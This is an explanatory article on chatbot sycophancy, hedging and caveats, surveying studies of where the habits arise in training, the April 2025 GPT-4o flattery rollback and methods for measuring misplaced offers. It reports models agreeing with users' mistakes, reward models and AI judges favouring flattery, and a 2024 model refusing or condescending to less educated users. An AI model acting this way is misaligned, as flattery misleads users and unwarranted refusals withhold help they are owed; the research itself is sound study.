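Users treat plain wording much like confident wording. In an experiment with 25 American participants, people chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones. When the wording was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A wrong answer stated plainly therefore misleads people much as one stated confidently does.

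In a further experiment, participants played 50 rounds of a quiz about capital cities with a simulated assistant and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on it. When the assistant's wording matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and made the right choice only 86% of the time in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead and recovered to 98%. At least in this quiz, needless hedges did less lasting damage than misplaced confidence.

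Zhou and colleagues examined nine models from 2023. When prompted to express their certainty, the models were wrong in 47% of the answers they worded confidently, but this figure shouldn't be applied to current models. More recent results show that hedges and caveats can still change separately. OpenAI designed GPT‑5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats than earlier models. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, where the model scored 4.0 percentage points higher than GPT‑5.2 Instant for hedging when nobody could remove the uncertainty.

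However, it scored 10.1 points lower for seeking context before referring someone for care. Context is needed to distinguish a necessary referral from a defensive one. Without it, a model can err in either direction, by sending someone with a mild cold to a doctor or by failing to send someone with chest pain. Its overall score fell slightly, from 55.4% to 54.1%, so the improvement in hedging didn't make it better at health conversations in general.

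A chatbot's answer to a vague request can be overconfident or overcautious. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) observed that chatbots used for recommendations often made a wrong assumption, hedged at length or refused when a request was vague. They conjecture that this happens partly because raters judge single answers. A short question such as "Which season do you mean?" looks unhelpful by itself, because its benefit comes a turn later. A rater who sees only one turn may prefer an answer that guesses or covers every possibility.

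### Caution that depends on who is asking

A chatbot may also talk down to some users more than others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. The questions came from a set of 1,000 on science and a set of 817 on common misconceptions. They were the same for every biography, so any consistent difference in the answers had to come from the biography.

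All three models were less accurate on the misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or someone who wasn't a native speaker of English. Accuracy fell most when both were true. The Claude Opus of early 2024 also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT‑4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase.

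When Poole-Dayan and colleagues then read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some refusals imitated the user's supposed way of speaking. In others, Claude said it couldn't give "a confident answer" because the terminology seemed outside the user's experience of life in a small village.

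That refusal is worded as a hedge, but the user's education doesn't affect whether the model knows a scientific fact. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found cases in which Claude withheld an answer from one user and gave it correctly to another. Analysts can use their method to check whether a hedge reflects real uncertainty, by asking the same question on behalf of different people. If the model becomes less certain only for some of them, it is responding to the person rather than the evidence.

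The percentages describe models from 2024 and shouldn't be used to judge later ones. The biographies were often stereotyped, which may have exaggerated the effect, and few users describe themselves before asking a science question. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may already have this kind of information. A developer can repeat the experiment on a current model, using details that real users mention in passing, such as a job or a home town.

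A chatbot still has to adapt its answers to its users. If someone asks in hesitant English how much paracetamol they can take, the answer may need shorter sentences and simpler words, but it should include the same maximum dose anyone else would be given and the same warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol.

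## Finding where in training a habit comes from

Knowing what a move does to the user doesn't tell a developer what to change. If a chatbot reassures people because its example answers do, editing the system prompt may only hide the habit. If the system prompt is responsible, retraining the model would waste months. A habit can get in at seven points, shown here in the order in which they usually act. (A base model is one that has had pretraining and no fine-tuning.)

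| Source | How the habit gets in | What would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | People make the move in similar situations in the text | The base model already makes the move when it continues a conversation |
| Example answers | The writers, or the older models that wrote the examples, made the move | The rate jumps after supervised fine-tuning, and falls if the developer retrains without those examples |
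| Rater preferences | Raters like the move, or like something that comes with it | Raters choose the answer with the move over a matched answer without it |
| Reward model | The reward model overvalues the move | Adding the move raises an answer's score when raters are indifferent to it |
| User feedback signals | People give a thumbs-up to answers that please them | The rate rises with the weight that the developer gives to this feedback |
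| Targeted safety training | Caution learned for dangerous cases spreads to harmless ones | The habit starts with that training and is most common on harmless messages that resemble the dangerous ones |
| System prompt | An instruction asks for the move or encourages it indirectly | The same model stops making the move when it runs without the prompt |

One habit can have several sources. For instance, the example answers used in training often come from older chatbots, so they may pass on the tastes of the raters who judged those chatbots. Fixing a habit is weak evidence of its cause, because a new line in a system prompt can suppress a habit that came from training. The best evidence comes from changing one source while leaving the others alone. A company can do this with its own models, but outsiders mostly depend on a few small open models whose makers publish checkpoints, the versions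 saved after each stage of training.

### How reward training turns a small bonus into a habit

Developers who train a model to earn reward usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without it, the model can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. For a given request, let *p*(*y*) be the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, *q*(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training tries to maximise

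average reward − *β* × KL(*q*, *p*)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and *β* sets how heavily drifting counts against the model. The best possible set of probabilities is

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing does better, call this solution *q*\*. The quantity being maximised then equals *β* ln *Z* − *β* × KL(*q*, *q*\*) for any *q*. A divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when *q* and *q*\* are the same.

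Suppose two answers are identical except that one opens with a compliment, which adds Δ to its reward. Dividing their probabilities cancels *Z*, so training multiplies the odds of the answer with the compliment over the one without it by exp(Δ/*β*). If the compliment adds the same Δ to every answer, the overall odds that an answer opens with a compliment grow by the same factor.

Suppose the starting model compliments the user in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 0.25. With Δ = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, training multiplies those odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, which is a rate of 65%. In the usual design of a reward model, a difference of 0.5 means that raters would choose the complimentary answer 62% of the time, so a modest preference among raters has more than tripled the rate of compliments.

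The result depends heavily on *β* and on the starting rate. With Δ fixed at 0.5, the final rates are:

| Starting rate | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.25 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 99% |

A move that the starting model never makes stays at zero probability however high its reward would be, so an earlier stage has to introduce it. A habit can therefore come from two stages, one that introduced the move and another that made it common. The formula also applies to each request separately. If the reward model gives lower scores to misplaced compliments, Δ is negative on requests that don't call for a compliment, and misplaced compliments become rarer.

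*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study agreement with users' mistakes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper's *β* is the inverse of the one here, so 0.25 becomes 4.) It also covers answers that differ in other ways, where a move becomes more common exactly when the answers containing it have a higher average of exp(*r*/*β*) than the answers without it. Under light training, this means comparing average rewards. Under heavy training, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others, and the paper gives an example in which light training increases a habit and heavy training reduces it. The change seen in a short trial run may therefore be the opposite of the change in the full run.

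The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting them, and publicly available reward models scored every answer. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers from another model and kept only the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

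Part of the difference in scores may be due to tone, because the instruction to support the user could have made those answers sound more encouraging. The experiment also started from a model already trained on example answers, so it can't show where the tendency began.

### What raters and reward models favour

A common explanation of sycophancy is that raters like agreement and models learn to supply it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three public collections of rater preferences. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, and the researchers counted how often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one:

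| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers for Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the extra agreement was deserved, because the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter.

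Under the amplification formula, even a weak lean in the preference data can make a habit much more common. Excluding ties, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.35. With *β* at 0.25, that would raise a habit's frequency from 20% to 51%, whereas the lean in Community Alignment would raise it only to 27%. This calculation assumes that agreement itself caused the choices, but the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these collections to check.

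A reward model can also favour things that raters don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest similar. In their illustration of sycophancy, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes one that tells the user they were right to ask and praises their "insightful question". The researchers compared the choices of people, four reward models and three AI judges (general-purpose models asked to pick the better answer).

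People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while the AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. The reward models favoured it about as often as people did overall, but often disagreed with them about individual pairs. Replacing human raters with an AI judge may therefore introduce a preference for sycophantic responses that the raters did not have.

The reward models did much worse on vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Their choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs, and they favoured the vague version too often. Vagueness is different from hedging, since "exercise supports health" is vague but contains no hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that another reward model gave lower scores to phrases such as "I think". If one reward model had both biases, training would favour answers that sound certain but make few specific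 claims.

An AI judge's instructions can also introduce a bias by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge that applied the criteria for either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained for the opposite values. Training amplified the bias, as the gap grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points after 1,000.

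A gap of three points is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to cause trouble. For 20 values picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can teach a model to agree, but not that they usually do.

### What happens at each stage

If reward training were the main source of sycophancy, a model should show little of it beforehand. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models at each major checkpoint, using three tests. SycEval measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user argued against it. A test from Perez and colleagues measured agreement with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT measured social sycophancy. The scores below are percentages, and "preference training" means the stage in which the model learns from chosen and rejected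 answers.

| Test | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
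| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every comparison, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score before that stage began. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and example answers are the main sources. They also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a pattern inside the model they had linked to sycophancy. The example answers activated it about as strongly as the preference data did, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers.

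The ELEPHANT results are the most relevant to the habits that users complain about. All three models became much more validating and indirect when they were trained on example answers. Validation is close to unasked reassurance, and indirectness includes hedging. The base models already often accepted the user's premise.

The researchers acknowledge an important gap in their case against blaming raters' preferences. Many of the example answers were written by larger chatbots that had already been through preference training, so the small models could have learned raters' tastes indirectly from those answers. The results still show that a model can learn the habit from example answers before its developer collects any preferences.

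Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways. It gave in 12% of the time after learning from example answers and 32% after preference training. This 20-point increase is much larger than the 3.3 points that Yang and colleagues found on SycEval at the same stage.

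Human raters did not cause this increase. For half of the preference data, OLMo's developers treated every answer from a large model, Qwen3‑32B, as better than the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3‑0.6B. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' rates predicted much of the variation in the trained model's rate (R² = 0.76).

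The training data contained no visible examples of the behaviour. A search found only 11 cases in which the user corrected a fact, and in most of those the user was asking for an update the model had missed. Removing up to 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible had little effect. A developer who searches the preference data for a habit and finds nothing can't rule that data out, and should also check how the models that wrote the answers behave.

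### Whether the findings can be reconciled

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the conflict by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the question came with a claim, such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes the user objected after the model had answered.

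Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the question, and shifted further for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons, the direction of the difference was the same in the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. This behaviour therefore seems to come from pretraining, which also fits the scores of 71–72% that Yang and colleagues found when base models responded to users' opinions.

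Giving in to a bare objection mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept their answers, while every fine-tuned checkpoint gave in more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. The habit was already present after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2.

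Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, scored 59% on SycEval but gave in to a bare objection at most about 20% of the time, probably because SycEval's users argue for their view, with reasons and eventually citations. When Yao and colleagues had the user name another answer instead of just objecting, Llama 3.1 8B switched to it about half the time, so a base model may resist a bare objection but still accept an answer the user suggests.

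The studies also agree more about individual models than their titles suggest. All three studies of Tülu 3 found that its preference training slightly reduced giving in, and both studies of OLMo 3 found an increase. Blank and colleagues then replaced the answers in Tülu 3's preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, and the rate of giving in more than doubled. The contents of the preference data matter more than whether a developer used preference training.

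Most of the evidence is therefore consistent. Pretraining makes models ready to follow claims, and example answers can teach them both giving in and validation. Preference training can strengthen or weaken these habits, depending on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. The size of the increase in OLMo 3 is still uncertain because nobody has run the tests by Yang and by Blank under matched conditions. All of these models are also far smaller than current commercial chatbots.

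Yao and colleagues warn that a model can change its answers less often without becoming less sycophantic. Fine-tuning made the gap between the scores of models' first and second choices two to twenty times wider. A model with a wider gap changes its answer less often, even when a claim influences it just as much. A falling rate of changed answers may therefore mean only that the model has become more certain, including about its mistakes.

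### Training five models to be warmer

An Oxford experiment shows that training on example answers alone can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT‑4o to make 3,667 chatbot answers sound warmer while keeping their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five existing models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning, using no raters and no reward model.

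The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness without stating a belief. But the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

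As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general did not explain the increase in errors after warmth training. Requesting warmth in a system prompt had a similar effect to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

Models trained on the rewritten answers endorsed false beliefs more often, even though the answers were not supposed to endorse any. A developer therefore can't predict every effect of a set of examples by reading them. One possible explanation is that the models had learned from earlier text that people often soften the truth when they are being kind. The five models had also been fine-tuned before the experiment, so the warm examples may have strengthened an existing tendency.

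### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT‑4o is the best-documented case in a commercial chatbot. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025 and had noticed a problem by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The prompt change reveals little about the cause of the flattery, which OpenAI attributes to training.

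OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one that followed on 2 May.

In that second account, OpenAI described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

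The amplification formula shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.2 and the thumbs signal, at full weight, raises it by 0.4. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of its full weight, Δ is −0.1 and, with *β* at 0.25, flattery falls from 20% to 14% of answers. If only that weight changes, to three quarters, Δ is +0.1 and flattery rises from 20% to 27%.

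Thumbs ratings may also favor agreement more than hired raters' ratings do, because users rate answers to their own messages and share any mistakes in them. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

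OpenAI's account is credible because the company admits several failures, and it fits the open-model studies' findings about small biases. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal, and again without the memory changes, would show how much each contributed.

### Costs that a single rating misses

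A rater comparing two answers sees a compliment once, but a regular user may see one in every answer, long after it has stopped meaning anything. Similarly, the rater can count a closing offer as extra help and move on, while the user has to read it, decide whether to reply, and perhaps do the same after the next answer. If this argument is right, Δ can be positive in the training data even though people would prefer a whole conversation without the move.

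In its first account, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which supports the general point. Pulipaka and colleagues also support it with their finding that nearly all sycophantic failures came after a model's first reply. Neither source establishes that a single rating misleads developers about compliments or offers.

An experiment could test this. One group of raters would compare single answers that differ only in whether they end with an offer. Another group would compare ten-turn conversations in which the same offers recur after every answer. If the argument is right, the first group would like the offers and the second would dislike them. If both groups liked them, developers would have to look for another reason for users' complaints.

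### Distress training and "take a breath"

In October 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. Users later complained that it told them to take a breath when they had asked ordinary questions. The model may have learned to comfort distressed users and then also comforted people whose messages only resembled theirs, such as someone asking a factual question about sleep.

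The idea is plausible because the Oxford experiment also found that a change in style could spread well beyond what the examples showed. But the main evidence so far is the order of events, and OpenAI released new models and made other changes in the same period. General training for warmth, an AI judge that rewarded empathy or a line in the system prompt could each have produced the same replies.

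The hypothesis makes predictions that would separate it from these alternatives:

- **Before and after.** Versions from before and after the October training should respond differently to the same calm questions, even with no system prompt. If the later version is no more comforting, the training is probably not the cause.
- **Resemblance.** Comfort should be more common on calm questions that share words with distressed ones. "How long can a person go without sleep?" should attract more of it than "How long can a fridge go without power?" Training for general warmth would be more likely to affect both.
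- **With and without.** If OpenAI trained two copies of one checkpoint and left the distress examples out of one, only the other should start telling calm users to breathe.

Outsiders can try the first two tests if the older versions are still available, although other changes between versions would make the comparison less clear. The third test would nearly settle the question, but only OpenAI can run it. If it confirmed the hypothesis, the distress training might still be worth keeping, but OpenAI would need to stop it from affecting replies to calm users.

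### Offers, caveats and what the model sees before it answers

A habit can also depend on text the product adds before the user's message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. When the profile matched the person asking, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT‑4o mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. The total increase fell to 2.4 points when 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated science, maths and coding conversation separated the profile from the question.

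The profiles and users were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often memory causes trouble in real use. But they are a reason to repeat any test with the chatbot's memory switched off.

Nearly all the evidence on where habits come from concerns agreement and validation. None of the studies that compare training stages measures closing offers, teasers or safety caveats. The best clue about offers is the March 2026 test of models without a system prompt, which found no teasers but many plain offers of extra work. Those offers must therefore come at least partly from training, though the test can't identify the stage. The only evidence on hedging comes from ELEPHANT's broad category of indirectness and the reward model that penalised uncertain wording. Training on example answers seems to make advice less direct, while reward training could discourage a useful "I think".

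Researchers could fill much of this gap with models that are already public. They could give every checkpoint of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 the same few hundred everyday questions and count the offers and caveats at each stage. If the number of offers jumped after supervised fine-tuning, they could check how many of the example answers end with one. If it jumped after preference training, they could compare the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers, as Blank and colleagues did. They could also add an offer to finished answers and see whether a reward model scores them higher. The same steps would work for caveats if some of the questions called for a warning, so that researchers would not mistake a drop in useful warnings for an improvement.

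## Measuring how often a habit occurs and how often it is misplaced

A developer who knows where a habit comes from still has to measure how large the problem is. This requires recording the context each time the habit occurs and including answers in which it doesn't.

### What to record for each answer

A coding scheme is a set of categories with rules for applying them, and the people who apply it are called coders. Suppose a user asks how long to roast a whole aubergine. The chatbot says about 45 minutes at 200°C and adds, "If you want, I can give you a recipe for baba ganoush." The user then asks about halved aubergines. A coder would make five entries:

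| Entry | What the coder records | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Which habit the answer shows, if any | Plain closing offer |
| Position | Where it falls in the answer and in the conversation | Last sentence of the first answer |
| Wording | The exact words, and whether they call for a reply | "If you want, I can..."; no reply needed |
| Occasion | The user's words that called for the move | None, since the user mentioned no dish |
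| Response | What the user did next | Asked more about roasting; no response to the offer |

The occasion is the hardest entry to code fairly, because a coder who has just read a kind remark will tend to find a reason for it. For praise and reassurance, coders can avoid this bias by judging the user's message before they see the answer. For closing offers, they also need to know whether the answer finished the job, so they should see the answer with the offer removed. For caveats, someone who knows the subject should write down beforehand what a sensible user would need to be told.

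Coders also need a rule for separating offers from questions that look like them. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that chatbots ask in four public collections of conversations, after removing those not addressed to the user, such as lines of role-play dialogue. They separated requests for context ("What topic should this be about?") and clarification ("What do you mean by X?") from what they call engagement maintenance ("Would you like me to continue?"). Their scheme covers only questions, so a study of closing offers would have to add a category for offers phrased as statements, like the one about baba ganoush.

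The response entry should note whether the user's next message was about the same task. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 exchanges in which somebody wanted help with a purchase. The user wrote again in 23 of them, but the later message was about the purchase in only 18. Counting all 23 as possible reactions to the advice would have overstated the evidence by about 28%. An AI assistant labelled the exchanges, and nobody checked its labels against those of human coders, so the counts are approximate.

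### Why the denominator should be occasions

Suppose coders go through 1,000 answers and find a closing offer in 420, a raw rate of 42%. They judge that 500 of the answers completed the request, with nothing in the conversation pointing to a further need. The other 500 left something open, such as a second task the user had mentioned. Model A made 300 of its offers after completed requests and 120 where something was open. Model B, tested on the same requests, made the same number of offers in different places:

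| | Offers in the 500 completed answers | Offers in the 500 answers that left something open | Raw rate | Misplacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 120 | 42% | 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 380 | 42% | 8% |

The raw rate doesn't distinguish these models, though one mostly offers help when nothing is left to do and the other mostly when work remains. It can also change even if a model behaves the same way. For example, if 800 of next month's 1,000 answers complete the request, Model A's raw rate will rise to 52.8%.

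The developer should watch the rate among open requests too. Deleting half of Model A's offers at random would cut its misplacement rate from 60% to 30%, which sounds like progress, but it would also cut its offers on open requests from 24% to 12%. (A third figure is easy to confuse with the misplacement rate. Of Model A's 420 offers, 300 were misplaced, or 71%. This is the chance that an offer is unnecessary, given that the user sees one, and it depends on the mix of requests.)

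*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) splits a rate by type of prompt. Phrases proposing a specific transaction, such as booking something or starting a trial, appeared in 1.11% of GPT‑5.4's answers to 383 purchase-related prompts. Tannenbaum then sorted the prompts by their wording, without looking at the answers. The rate was 9.52% for the 42 prompts that mentioned buying or booking, 0.21% for the 120 about prices or comparisons, and zero for the 221 that asked for a recommendation. The overall rate doesn't show that the model hardly ever proposed a transaction unless the prompt mentioned buying or booking.

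Even a low misplacement rate adds up for a regular user. If 5% of answers that call for no offer include one anyway, someone who asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one misplaced offer (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the answers are independent. In practice, models tend to repeat themselves within a conversation, so fewer users will get misplaced offers, but each of them will get more.

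### Searching for set phrases

The easiest way to find examples of a habit is to have software search for a list of phrases. The search takes minutes, gives the same result every time, and uses rules that anyone can inspect, but it misses any wording that isn't on the list.

Tannenbaum found what the paper calls soft follow-up offers in 4.31% of the same GPT‑5.4 answers. The March 2026 test of models without a system prompt found plain offers of extra work in 70.6% of answers from GPT‑5.4 mini. Some gap is expected because the models and questions were different, but the methods could account for much of it. Tannenbaum gives "if you'd like" and "I can help" as examples of soft follow-up phrases, and acknowledges that the paper's lists aren't exhaustive. Both of OpenAI's answers about baseball ended with "If you want, I can also", which contains neither phrase.

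The prompts are also unusual because Tannenbaum's company, Aiso, selected or generated them to track how chatbots mention its customers' brands. Aiso has commercial ties to a sales chatbot that would benefit if people believed ChatGPT can't sell. The 4.31% is best treated as the frequency of some phrases in answers to one company's prompts. It is weak evidence of how often GPT‑5.4 makes offers to ordinary users, and it doesn't measure how many of those offers were misplaced.

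Searching for a fixed list of phrases can make a habit seem to disappear when only the wording has changed. A list made before ChatGPT switched to "If you want, I can" would have shown a steep fall in offers. A search can also flag text that isn't an offer, such as a recipe that says to add chilli "if you'd like". Limiting the search to the last two sentences of an answer would remove many of these false alarms.

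### How far human coders agree

People can recognise an offer in any wording and judge whether the conversation called for it, but they are slow and they disagree. To measure how much they disagree, two coders code the same answers independently. Suppose they check 200 answers for closing offers. They agree that 70 answers contain an offer and 90 do not. Of the other 40, 20 contain an offer according to only the first coder, and 20 according to only the second.

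They agree on 160 answers, or 80%, but they would agree on many by luck. Each coder said yes to 90 answers, or 45%. Two people who said yes at random 45% of the time would both say yes to 20.25% of answers (0.45²) and both say no to 30.25% (0.55²), so they would agree on 50.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the coders covered:

κ = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.60

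A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By common rules of thumb, 0.60 is about where "moderate" agreement becomes "substantial", but reading the 40 disagreements is more useful than knowing the label. It might show that one coder counts "Let me know how it goes!" as an offer and the other doesn't. The coders can then add a rule and test it on new answers, since they have already discussed the old ones.

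Graders agree far more on some categories than on others. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had research assistants grade 56 conversations between ChatGPT and a simulated user, with two graders for each conversation. The graders' kappa was 0.73 for whether a reply referred the user to outside help, but 0.195 for whether it contained "overt praise or sycophancy". Advice to call a crisis line is easy to identify, whereas graders have to decide how much praise counts as sycophancy. Splitting that category into narrower ones, such as "praises the question" and "denies a fault the user hadn't mentioned", would probably help. Kirgis and colleagues suggest fewer overlapping categories and more training.

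High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right. If two coders both think every "good question" is harmless, they will agree perfectly and both fail to flag the habit.

### Using a model as the judge

A language model can also do the coding, given the rules and the conversation. Using a model as the judge has become the usual method in large studies because it can read thousands of answers in a day and recognise an offer even when the wording is unfamiliar. Borah and colleagues used GPT‑5 mini, which agreed with human coders 92% of the time (κ = 0.82) on whether a chatbot's question was meant to make the user think, for example about their assumptions. But the results of the human check don't show how well the judge recognised engagement maintenance, the category closest to a closing offer. A judge needs to be checked separately on every category an analyst intends to use.

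The check should include more than the percentage of agreement. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a test for "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users against their own intentions, compared three judges with human coders. On sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.27. Sycophancy was rare in the data, so a judge could agree with people on most answers by always marking it absent. GPT‑4o's kappa for sycophancy was 0.73.

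Judges also differ in strictness. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used three models to judge whether chatbots followed the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and GPT‑4.1 relatively harsh, and both slightly favoured their own answers when applying their own company's rules. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenAI's rule that refusals should be brief and never preachy was easy to judge, but they thought the wording of its rule about preventing imminent harm led judges to mark acceptable answers as violations.

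A judge that shares the habit is a more serious problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges can favour flattery more than people do. A model that ends most of its own answers with an offer may likewise treat an offer as part of a good answer. The risk is greatest when the judge decides whether an answer is helpful or manipulative. Having it copy out any sentence that offers more work, along with the user's words that called for it, reduces the risk because a person can check both. Using judges from several companies reduces favouritism, but it doesn't remove a preference they all share.

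### Correcting a count for the detector's mistakes

An analyst who knows how often a detector errs can correct its count, whether the detector is a phrase list or a model. Its sensitivity is the share of real offers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of answers without an offer that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a detector flags 42% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If the true rate is *p*, it flags 90% of the answers with an offer and 5% of the rest:

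0.42 = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.42 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.37 / 0.85 ≈ 43.5%

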